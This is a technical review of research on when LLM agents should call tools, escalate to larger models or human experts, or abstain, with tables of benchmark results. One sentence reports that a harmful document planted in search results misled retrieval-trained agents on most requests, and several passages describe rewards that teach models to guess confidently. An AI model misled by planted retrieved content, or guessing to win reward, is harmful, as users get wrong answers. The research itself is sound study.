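A developer can use a probe without knowing what the model recognizes. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, from May 2026, trained probes on 900 tasks and tested them on 2,250 others, covering arithmetic, factual lookups and tracing the steps of a procedure. Across six models, the probes predicted whether the model needed a tool with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. The system then wrote the opening of the model's reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that it needed one, and let the model continue. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but the effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

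The same paper tested four signals in the same system with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the few direct comparisons between signal families. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of calls per task in brackets. Without a gate, the model scored 89.2% with 0.94 calls.

| Signal | More calls | Fewer calls | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) |
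| Probability of "no" when asked if it can manage alone | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| Probability that its first token opens a tool call | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | – | – | 82.4% (0.52) |

The probe was the best signal at every level shown. It was also the only signal trained on labelled examples of this model's failures on the same kinds of task, so part of its advantage comes from the labels rather than from its inputs.

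The tasks' visible difficulty made prediction easier. An easy item might ask for 20 + 20, and a hard one for a product in the trillions or a fact about an invented place. To test how much the probe relied on this difference, the researchers trained a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it reached 82.2%, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's own failures. The researchers acknowledge that the original probe may still rely on surface cues.

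The signal was weaker on ordinary question sets. Probes trained separately on each of six sets had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, and the probe from the original tasks scored 0.67 to 0.80 without retraining. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions need several facts, the gate cut searches by 56% and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 39.2%. That is a gain of seven questions out of 250, with a threshold chosen on the same questions. An instruction that made tool use mandatory cut searches by almost as much (53%) without any probe, apparently because the model stopped repeating searches. Accuracy with that instruction was 36.0%.

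### What switches a tool call on

Tool calls follow need only loosely, so something else must influence them. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues found that formatting instructions and the wording of the request both have a strong influence. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B opened its reply with a tool call when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

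They averaged the difference in hidden states over 300 pairs to obtain a direction associated with calling a tool. On 200 new pairs, adding this direction made the model open with a tool call on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the others. They also tested it on long customer service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with 16 to 43 tools available. There, adding the direction produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text, and subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. A random change of the same size altered at most 1.5% of decisions. These tests measured only whether the model started a call, not whether it chose the right tool or finished the task.

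Next they removed parts of the instructions. With the full set, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutrally worded requests and 0.4% for requests to analyse or discuss. With only the template that shows how to format a call, the average was above 99% for both. Without that template, it was close to zero. The formatting instructions create a strong tendency to call, and verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. The researchers found the same suppression in all seven models they studied, which came from three developers.

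Suppression is often correct, since discussing a function may not require running it. But the experiment never varied how hard the task was for the model, so the direction indicates that a model is about to call a tool, not that it should. A monitor built on it would reproduce the model's existing habits. The finding also offers another explanation for Cheng and colleagues' mismatches. A model may call a calculator for an easy sum because the instructions show it how, without assessing whether it can do the sum itself. The mismatch would then not come from a failure to act on such an assessment.

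### Predicting failure in long tasks

Most of these experiments concern one decision about one question. In a long task, the system has to judge from an unfinished run whether the agent is likely to fail. Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, the probability that they would eventually succeed. They compared this forecast with the running product of the agent's confidence in each step, and with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, pooled over all steps.

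| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA research questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken predicted failure far better than the agent's own forecast, because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue until they use up their 50 steps. On HotpotQA, most runs took three steps, so the step count carried little information. The agent's forecast ranked runs slightly better there, but the difference was not statistically significant. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the forecast clearly beat the step count but was overconfident at every step.

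Llama's forecast was worse than guessing, and its growing overconfidence during a run may explain much of that. Its stated chance of success exceeded the actual success rate by 30 percentage points over the first ten steps and by 83 points over the last ten. It became more optimistic as the runs still in progress became more likely to fail. Qwen3.5-9B went from underestimating its chances by 12 points to overestimating them by 42. All four models, including Gemini, were overconfident late in the run.

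Correcting the scores afterwards did not solve this. For Llama's ALFWorld runs, Lin and colleagues fitted a curve that converted stated confidence into observed success rates. Calibration became almost perfect, but the AUROC rose only to 0.498. The corrected forecast was nearly constant, like the model from the first section that gives every answer a confidence of 60%. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, a single correction for all steps left the overconfidence in the last steps almost unchanged, because the correction averaged it with underconfidence in the early steps. A system that relies on such forecasts would need to check them separately for early and late steps.

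Step count predicts failure well but is of limited use as a trigger for help. Two agents at step 10 have the same count, so it can't be used to tell which one needs it. The count becomes informative mainly when runs are already long, which may be too late for help to matter. Lin and colleagues argue that a system should instead estimate how much a particular intervention would improve the outcome. Two runs may be equally likely to fail even though one needs only a quick answer from the user and the other has already cancelled the wrong ticket.

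The experiments did not include token entropy, repeated samples or probes, so a better signal for long tasks may exist. UProp, which needs ten runs of each task, is one candidate. For now, an agent's stated confidence should at least predict failure better than a step counter before a developer uses it.

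## Passing hard questions to a stronger model, a specialist or a person

A system can also use the signals in the last section to decide when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. The larger model is still a language model and often fails on the same questions, a problem that search mostly avoids.

### How a cascade works

Bouchard describes the procedure for any number of models:

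1. Order the models by average cost per question, and set a confidence threshold for each one except the last.
2. Send the question to the cheapest model, which returns an answer and a confidence score.
3. If the score reaches that model's threshold, return the answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, send the question to the next model and repeat.
5. If the question reaches the last model, return its answer whatever its confidence.

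In a cascade, the operator pays for every model called, including those whose answers the system discards. A router avoids this by choosing a model from the question alone. Suppose a large model costs 12 times as much as a small one and handles 30% of the questions. If one small-model answer costs 1 unit, a cascade costs 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.6 units per question and a router costs 0.7 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3. For the extra 0.3 units, the cascade can base its decision on the small model's answer. The difference grows if the confidence score requires several answers to each question.

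### Predicting an error and predicting a fix

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, October 2026) tested how well a signal predicts the small model's errors, and how well it predicts errors that the large model would correct.

They used 250 GSM8K word problems and two Gemma 3 models, of 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The small model answered each problem ten times, and its most common answer counted as its reply. The signal was semantic entropy, which is high when the ten answers disagree in meaning. The published accuracies give these counts:

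| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

The small model got 37.2% right and the large one 48.4%. Always picking the better of the two would give 57.2%.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors, but only 0.734 for predicting fixes by the large model. Most of that drop comes from the change of target. If a score separated the small model's errors perfectly from its right answers, but couldn't tell the 50 errors that the large model would fix from the 107 that it wouldn't, its AUROC for predicting fixes would be only 0.73. Each fixable error would rank above the 93 right answers and tie with the 107 other errors. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be (93 + 53.5)/200.

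The small model's samples contain no direct information about the large model, so they can predict its failures only because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Semantic entropy predicted the large model's failures with an AUROC of 0.639, about the same as the number of calculation steps in the official solution (0.633).

Both models did badly, considering that these were school problems. On the same benchmark, *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 87% for a model with 9 billion parameters and 92% for one with 14 billion. Pishehvar and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some of the large model's working, although Sun and colleagues set an even shorter limit. With a stronger large model, escalating would probably replace fewer right answers with wrong ones, so a router would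 have fewer to protect.

### What routing gained

Pishehvar and colleagues escalated the questions with the highest semantic entropy and compared the result with escalating the same number at random.

| Share escalated | Accuracy, by semantic entropy | Accuracy, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 17% | 42.4% | 39.1% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 77% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
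| 100% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

At 56% escalation, the system was 4.4 points more accurate than the large model alone, because it kept some right answers to questions the large model would have gotten wrong. The published rates imply that, among the roughly 140 escalated answers, the large model fixed 45 and replaced 6 right answers with wrong ones. Neither model could answer about 77 of those questions, so more than half of the calls to the large model did not help. The 52.8% figure is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best point on a curve measured on the same questions. On another 150 GSM8K problems, the AUROC was 0.863 for predicting errors and 0.648 for predicting fixes.

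Bouchard derived a formula that explains the size of the gain. For two models, the average advantage over random escalation, taken across all escalation rates, is

s(1 − s)(A − 0.5) − l(1 − l)(B − 0.5)

Here s and l are the accuracies of the small and large models, and A and B are the AUROCs of the confidence score for predicting whether each model is right. Pishehvar and colleagues' figures give 0.087 − 0.035, an advantage of 5.2 points, which agrees with the average over their measured curve. The subtracted term accounts for escalations that the large model can't help with. It removes two-fifths of the advantage that the confidence score would provide if the score were unrelated to the large model's errors.

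### When ten samples cost more than the large model

Semantic entropy requires several complete answers before the system can decide anything, even on questions it won't escalate. Let k be the number of samples, r the share of questions escalated, and γ the cost of a large-model answer in units of one small-model answer. The cascade costs k + rγ per question, and always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper when k + rγ < γ, which rearranges to

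γ > k/(1 − r)

With ten samples per question and 56% of questions escalated, the cascade would save compute only if the large model used more than about 23 times as much per sample as the small one. Judging by parameter count, it used about 12 times as much. If one small-model sample is one unit of compute, the cascade used 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, 39% more than sending every question to the large model.

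Pishehvar and colleagues then repeated the test with fewer samples. The combined signal in the table adds the small model's token probabilities to semantic entropy.

| Samples | Signal | Share escalated | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Semantic entropy | 56% | 52.8% | 16.7 |
| 5 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Combined | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 3 | Combined | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
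| – | Always the large model | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |

Sampling five answers detected the small model's errors as well as sampling ten did, with an AUROC of 0.865 compared with 0.862 in the repeat run. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791. The small model's accuracy also fell, from 39.2% with ten samples to 31.2% with three, because a majority of three answers is less reliable. With five samples, the cascade cost 3% to 18% less than the large model and got six to nine more questions right out of 250. These savings are approximate because parameter count is only a proxy for price and the figures leave out the cost of the separate model that compares the answers.

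A cheaper option is to look up how the models did on similar questions. Pishehvar and colleagues stored the models' results on 150 GSM8K problems and predicted the outcome of each new problem from its nearest neighbours. This cut the cost to 6.8 units, but the AUROC for predicting the small model's errors was only 0.607. Escalating the same share of questions at random would cost 6.7 units, so the saving comes from calling the large model less often, not from the lookup. Building the store cost 3,300 units, which an operator who would otherwise always use the large model would recover after about 635 questions.

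### An arithmetic test that a simple rule could match

A signal can score well because it tracks how hard a question looks. Pishehvar and colleagues wrote 96 arithmetic problems that varied in the number of digits and operations. Over two runs, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 and 0.867. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling any model, so an operator could have made equally good decisions by reading the question.

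GSM8K passed the same check. Counting the steps in the official solution predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.649, even though that rule used the answer key and semantic entropy didn't. The arithmetic test's second flaw was that a perfect router would have answered only two more questions correctly than the large model alone.

The lookup method had also seemed excellent on arithmetic, where it predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. Pishehvar and colleagues suspected that it was only matching questions of similar difficulty, because a problem's difficulty correlated at 0.98 with that of its neighbours. They predicted that the method would fail on GSM8K, where difficulty is less visible in the wording, and its AUROC there was 0.518.

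A probe trained on a small model's hidden states to directly predict fixes raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895 on another arithmetic set. But the test had only 26 questions, and the probe increased the number of right answers from 15 to 16.

### When both models lack the fact

PopQA asks about people and things, many of them obscure. In a preliminary sample, the large model got 28% right and the small one 12%. Both scores had been less than half as high until the researchers found a fault in their grading software, which kept only the last sentence of each reply. It marked "George Rankin was a politician" as wrong when another sentence followed.

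Neither model could answer the remaining 72% of the questions, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong. A router could therefore have saved money on this sample but not improved on the large model's accuracy. Most of the questions required a search rather than a larger model, so Pishehvar and colleagues dropped PopQA from their tests of escalation.

### Agreement between different models

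A system can ask several small models, rather than sampling one repeatedly, and escalate when their answers differ. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) scores each answer by its average similarity to the others. The system returns the highest-scoring answer if its score is high enough and otherwise calls Llama 3.1 70B. The method needs no training and no access to token probabilities, so it works with closed models.

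Using 40% of the large model's compute, this system answered 84.3% of SQuAD reading questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone and 82.3% for the best cascade based on token probabilities. The small models can run at the same time, which also reduces the delay. The system reached 98% of the large model's quality in 163 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the large model.

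On TriviaQA, however, where the models had to answer from memory, the agreement system scored 75.0%, below the token-probability cascade (77.6%) and the large model (80.7%). SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, so agreement there can show that the models read the passage the same way. Without a passage, several small models may lack the same fact.

### More than two models

Allowing more than two models in a cascade usually didn't improve accuracy in Bouchard's May 2026 test, which used the eight models and five sets of questions mentioned earlier, with nine confidence scores. For each budget, Bouchard searched for the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model the budget allowed. Allowing three, four or five models gave no improvement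 over two in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Each extra threshold can fit the first half of the questions by chance, but that is only part of the explanation. When Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, which removes this handicap, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five sets.

The quality of the scores matters more. The real scores predicted the first model's errors with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80. With simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five sets. The gain disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, even though the AUROC stayed at 0.9.

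For operators who do use a longer chain, Bouchard derived a rule for setting the thresholds. At the best settings, escalating slightly more at any threshold adds the same accuracy per unit of extra cost. If one threshold added more accuracy per unit of cost than another, the operator could escalate more at the first and less at the second, and gain accuracy without spending more.

### Stopping before the larger model

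In an ordinary cascade, a question goes to the large model whenever the small model has low confidence, even if the large model is no more likely to answer correctly. In 2025, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson described an alternative called early abstention, which lets the small model abstain without passing the question on. If the large model would also have abstained, stopping early gives the same result and avoids the charge for the second call.

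On GSM8K, at 56% escalation with ten samples, calls on questions that neither model could answer accounted for about 3.7 of the 16.7 units per question. To avoid those calls, the system would have to predict when both models would fail, and semantic entropy predicted the large model's failures only weakly. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest abstention as a third option but did not test it.

Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, built a cascade that answers multiple-choice questions about telecommunications with Qwen2-1.5B first, Qwen2-7B second and a human expert last. It can also skip the larger model and send a question straight to the expert. Each model has two scores. One is its average confidence in the answer. The other is how much its confidence varies across slightly different versions of its last layer, or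 across differently worded prompts. High variation suggests that the model lacks knowledge.

If the small model seems to lack knowledge, the question goes to the larger model, which may know more. If the small model seems to know the subject but has low confidence, the question is assumed to be ambiguous and goes directly to the expert.

The experiment doesn't show whether this shortcut helps, because Hou and colleagues didn't test a version without it. Their cost figures are also a poor guide to real savings. They set the costs at 1.5 for the small model, 7 for the larger one (7 billion parameters) and 10 for the human expert, so the expert costs only 1.4 times as much as the larger model. The formula includes only the cost of the final answer and leaves out earlier attempts. When the scores require ten prompts, they multiply the models' costs by ten, which makes even the small model (15)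 more expensive than the expert.

### Guarantees on the error rate

An operator can choose thresholds that gave an acceptable error rate on past questions, but that rate may have been partly luck. Hou and colleagues therefore add a statistical test. They allowed their cascade to disagree with the expert on at most 30% of questions, and required their method for choosing thresholds to meet that limit with 95% probability.

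The safety margin is wide when there are few test questions. With 100 questions and the main experiment's settings, a pair of thresholds passed only if the cascade made at most 14 errors, an error rate less than half the permitted one. Qwen2-7B alone was wrong about 30% of the time, so the cascade could pass only by sending more questions to the expert, whose answers counted as right by definition. When thresholds were chosen without the test, the error rate exceeded the limit.

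Sun and colleagues, in a paper from November 2026, set a separate error limit for each model in a cascade of three. They count the wrong answers a model accepts as a share of all questions, including those it never receives. If a model accepts its answers to 10 of 100 questions and 2 are wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it contributes only 2% to the cascade's total error rate. The three contributions add up to that total because the cascade accepts at most one answer per question.

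To test a model's contribution, the system runs the cascade on n new questions and counts the m wrong answers that the model accepts. The model passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its limit. Adding 1 to both counts treats the next question as an error, as a precaution. For example, the first model accepted 81 wrong answers on 318 MMLU exam questions, which gives 82/319, or 25.7%, just inside its limit of 26.3%. If all three models pass, the system goes into use. The share of wrong accepted answers then stays within the overall limit on average over repetitions of the whole procedure.

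The main results used an overall limit of 45%, which is too high for most products. The lowest limits that passed on the three benchmarks were 30%, 35% and 40%. Even at 45%, the cascade did worse than its middle model, GLM-4-9B, would have done alone. Costs in the table are relative to a simpler confidence-based cascade.

| Benchmark | Cascade accuracy | Cascade cost | Middle model accuracy | Middle model cost |
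|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

An operator should therefore compare a guaranteed cascade with each of its models alone before using it. The guarantee also excludes questions where no model was confident enough for its answer to be accepted. The system still returns the most confident answer to these questions. In the tests this happened on only 3 of 900 questions, all in GSM8K.

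The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the certification questions. This may not have held even within the experiment. On MMLU, wrong accepted answers made up about 40% of the certification questions but only 17% of the final test questions, a gap too large to be chance. This mismatch made the guarantee too cautious, but it would be too optimistic for a product whose customers start asking harder questions. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that crafted inputs can also distort confidence-based routing.

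### Abstaining with a reason

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained smaller agents to explain why they abstain. They worked on a shopping platform's assistant for merchants, in which a coordinating model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes requests to specialised agents based on Qwen3-32B. One agent builds lists of customers, and another answers questions about sales. When an agent can't do a task, it returns one of four reasons with a short explanation:

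| Reason | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | Ask the merchant what it means |
| Information is missing | Ask for the missing detail |
| The agent lacks the function | Say so and suggest an alternative |
| The request belongs to another agent | Send it there |

For example, a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50. The platform has no filters for age or gender, but the original agent searched for customers with tags such as "male", and the assistant reported that there were no such customers. The retrained agent replied that the filters were unavailable, so the assistant could explain this and offer other criteria. Another merchant wanted customers who had visited several times without buying. The original agent ignored the repeated visits, while the retrained one named the agent that could tag those visitors, and the coordinator sent the task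 to that agent.

To make the training examples, Xie and colleagues had four language models review about 13,800 real requests, using instructions refined on 1,202 requests that human annotators had already labelled. A request became an abstention example only when all four models agreed on the reason to abstain, which produced 1,086 such examples.

On 4,000 test requests, the share of acceptable responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the agents' instructions, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. The improvement came almost entirely from the customer-list agent, whose rate of correct content rose from 61.9% to 82.7%, while the sales agent's hardly changed. Abstention was the right response to about 24% of requests to the customer-list agent, compared with under 2% of requests to the sales agent.

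Human experts also compared the two systems on 2,000 real requests from June 2026 and judged 84% of the new system's sessions successful, against 71.5% for the old one. When the retrained agents abstained, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they abstained on only 70% of the requests they should have declined and tried to answer the rest.

The experiment didn't include agents that abstained without giving a reason, so it doesn't separate the value of the explanation from the value of abstaining. An explanation can also lead to the wrong remedy. One merchant asked for customers who had bought products of the type "French Horns, Trombones, or Trumpets". The retrained agent reported missing information, and the assistant asked the merchant which products that meant, although searching the shop's catalogue might have answered the question.

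Xie and colleagues spent $3,293 on labelling and training, while having one language model separately check every request would cost about $90,000 for 10 million requests.

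## Training agents to search when they do not know

Most of the systems described so far leave the model unchanged and add a gate or a second model around it. A developer can instead train the model itself to search or hold back when it doesn't know the answer. Experiments with this kind of training come closest to directly testing whether that works better than guessing. Researchers train one copy of a base model this way and another to answer every question, then give both copies the same search engine and questions. Differences in size and original knowledge then can't explain the result. However, training may also change what each copy remembers and how well it searches.

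### What a reward for right answers teaches

Most of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual reward gives points only for a correct final answer. The table compares this reward with the score from the earlier worked example, which subtracts 1 for an error and 0.1 for each call.

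| What the agent does | Usual training reward | Score in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly from memory | 1 | 1 |
| Answers correctly after one search | 1 | 0.9 |
| Answers correctly after five searches | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers wrongly from memory | 0 | −1 |
| Says "I don't know" without searching | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual training reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. In the worked example, the same guess would score −0.8 on average. The usual reward also favours a search that raises the chance of a right answer from 95% to 96%. In the worked example, the improved accuracy would add 0.02 to the average score, but the search would incur a penalty of 0.1.

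Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same question:

1. The model attempts one question several times, for example eight.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. A cap limits the size of each change.

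Suppose two of the eight attempts are right, five are wrong and one says "I don't know". The average score is 0.25. After step 3, each right attempt has a value of +1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, all eight score zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This reward therefore never encourages the model to say "I don't know".

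In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with GRPO to give right answers, using 80 questions that each need several facts. They told both models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. Training raised the number of right answers from 33 to 41, but it also raised wrong answers from 32 to 36 and cut "I don't know" responses from 15 to 3. The trained version scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than twice the credit for a right one.

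Agents can also learn to search too much. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent only to answer correctly, and by training step 50 nearly every attempt included a search. Later in training, about half of all searches came after the agent already had enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for each search, the agent stopped making searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed around step 250. One difficulty is that the right amount of searching changes during training. The share of questions the agent could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

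### Learning when to start searching

An agent has to learn both when to search and when to give up after searching. If it learns only when to search, it will look up Friday's flight delays, find no answer, and name a delayed flight anyway.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, used written examples instead of a reward to teach models when to use a tool. They built more than 3,000 questions that mix easy and hard parts, such as simple and difficult arithmetic, or stable and fast-changing facts. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked the steps that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each choice. The tools were a code runner, a search engine and a way to ask the user. They then trained five models to imitate these solutions. The table compares each model before and after training. Before training, each model chose freely whether to use tools.

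| Model | Calls per maths problem | Maths problems right | Calls per question on current facts | Current facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.3% → 22.8% | 1.67 → 1.00 | 49% → 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.0% → 54.8% | 2.05 → 1.05 | 56% → 67% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.82 | 46.0% → 49.5% | 1.19 → 1.00 | 59% → 70% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.79 | 76.0% → 69.8% | 1.73 → 1.00 | 62% → 66% |
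| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.94 | 67.5% → 72.5% | 2.08 → 1.01 | 63% → 66% |

Part of the gain in maths came from undoing the harm done by tool use, since four of the five models did better without tools before training. On vague requests, four of the five asked the user more questions after training, and all five recovered more of the missing details. Qian and colleagues report 24% fewer tool calls and 37% better performance, but those figures are averages across all three kinds of task.

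The training may have taught the models which types of question call for a tool more than it taught them to recognize what they know. GPT-4o and the source data determined which steps needed a tool, and all five models were trained on the same solutions regardless of what each already knew. The researchers discarded any question that needed no tool, so the training data had no examples of answering entirely from memory. After training, Llama-3.1-8B still made 0.76 tool calls per problem on GSM8K and scored 83.4%, although it had scored 82.3% without tools before training.

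Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, labelled each training question by whether the model could answer it from memory. They first used GRPO to train the model to answer questions both from memory and with search. The model then answered each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers were right, the label was "I can answer this", and otherwise it was "I can't". A second round of GRPO rewarded the model for predicting the label. In use, the model first states whether it knows enough, and the system then gives it the matching instructions, either for answering from memory or for searching.

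The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven sets of factual questions. The table gives the results for Qwen. The last column is an estimate of what the same number of searches would achieve if the always-searching version answered randomly chosen questions and the memory-only version answered the rest.

| Training | Searches per question | Right answers | Right answers, random choice |
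|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0 | 23.1% | – |
| Penalty of 0.05 per search | 0.77 | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| IKEA | 0.88 | 35.3% | 31.1% |
| Bonus for the right decision | 1.00 | 34.1% | 32.2% |
| AdaSearch | 1.08 | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| Search-R1 (right answers only) | 1.64 | 38.1% | – |

Every selective method beat random choice, so the models learned something about when search helps. AdaSearch beat it by 3.0 points and IKEA by about 4. IKEA is an earlier method that gives a correct answer a higher reward when the agent used fewer searches, which also discourages extra searches once the agent has started searching. These margins are approximate because the researchers averaged accuracy over the seven sets but searches over all questions.

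None of the selective methods matched the accuracy of always searching. Compared with Search-R1, AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches and lost 2.1 points of accuracy. At Lin and colleagues' price of $5 per 1,000 searches, that trade is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than about 13 cents, ignoring any time saved. AdaSearch also overestimated what it could answer from memory. Qwen was right on only 45% of the questions it chose not to search, and Llama on 53%. This is partly because the label counts a question as known if the model gets it right half the time. Raising that threshold to 90% brought Qwen's accuracy to 36.8%, with 1.21 searches per question.

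Searching less also made AdaSearch less vulnerable to harmful documents, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. When the researchers planted a harmful document at the top of the first search results, it misled AdaSearch on 77% of requests and Search-R1 on 92%.

SAAS, from May 2026, updates its estimate of what the model knows throughout training. For each question the agent makes one group of attempts without search and another with it, and the penalty depends on the result:

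- If at least two attempts succeed without search, every search costs the agent part of its reward.
- If attempts succeed only with search, the agent loses reward only for searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used.
- In all other cases searching is free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so an agent can't gain by giving a quick wrong one. It starts only after accuracy has stopped improving. Once it started, the average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, and answer quality dipped only slightly.

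| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: right | Searches | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG (rewards useful search steps) | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

The 3B model's accuracy fell to 40.9% when the penalty was active from the beginning, and was 42.8% when the estimate of its knowledge was fixed before training. The reduction in searches looks reliable, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Tang and colleagues tried four values for the number of successes that counts as knowing the answer, and accuracy on the same seven sets used for the main comparison ranged from 43.0% to 45.8%, a wider gap than the lead over HiPRAG.

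The 7B agent trained with SAAS learned when to stop searching much better than when to start. Only 6.3% of its searches came after it had enough evidence, compared with 18.9% for Search-R1, but it still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The stopping rule also has a weakness, because a lucky guess after one search can make one search look sufficient when it isn't.

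### Paying for "I don't know"

SMART, AdaSearch and SAAS don't reward an agent for giving up when it lacks sufficient evidence, which is different from stopping because it has enough. When Lin and colleagues tested AdaSearch on unanswerable questions, they counted searching as the right decision, and the agent searched every time. They didn't score what the agent said after searching.

The simplest way to train an agent to abstain is to give it a fixed reward r for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the agent does best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below r. A reward of 0.5 therefore sets the same abstention threshold as in the worked example.

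BAPO, a training method from January 2026, gives the agent a bonus of 0.5 for answering "I don't know" only when none of its eight attempts at the question is right. It mostly withholds this bonus until accuracy stops improving, so that the agent learns to search first. After that, it still withholds the bonus when the eight attempts give four or more different answers, on the assumption that the agent is still exploring. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 questions, allowing up to three searches per question, and tested them on four sets of questions that require several facts to answer. The counts below are calculated from their published averages.

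| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, right answers only | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| 3B, BAPO | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| 3B, fixed 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| 7B, right answers only | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0% |
| 7B, BAPO | 50.5% | 35.9% | 13.6% |

With a 7B model, BAPO gave about 1 fewer right answer and 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the version that always answered. On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, it declined about 24% of the questions and got as many right as the always-answering version. With a 14B model, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, but the share of BAPO's answers that were right rose from 56.6% to 65.7%. The always-answering version also failed about three-quarters of the questions that BAPO declined, judged by the best of five attempts, and BAPO declined the rest unnecessarily.

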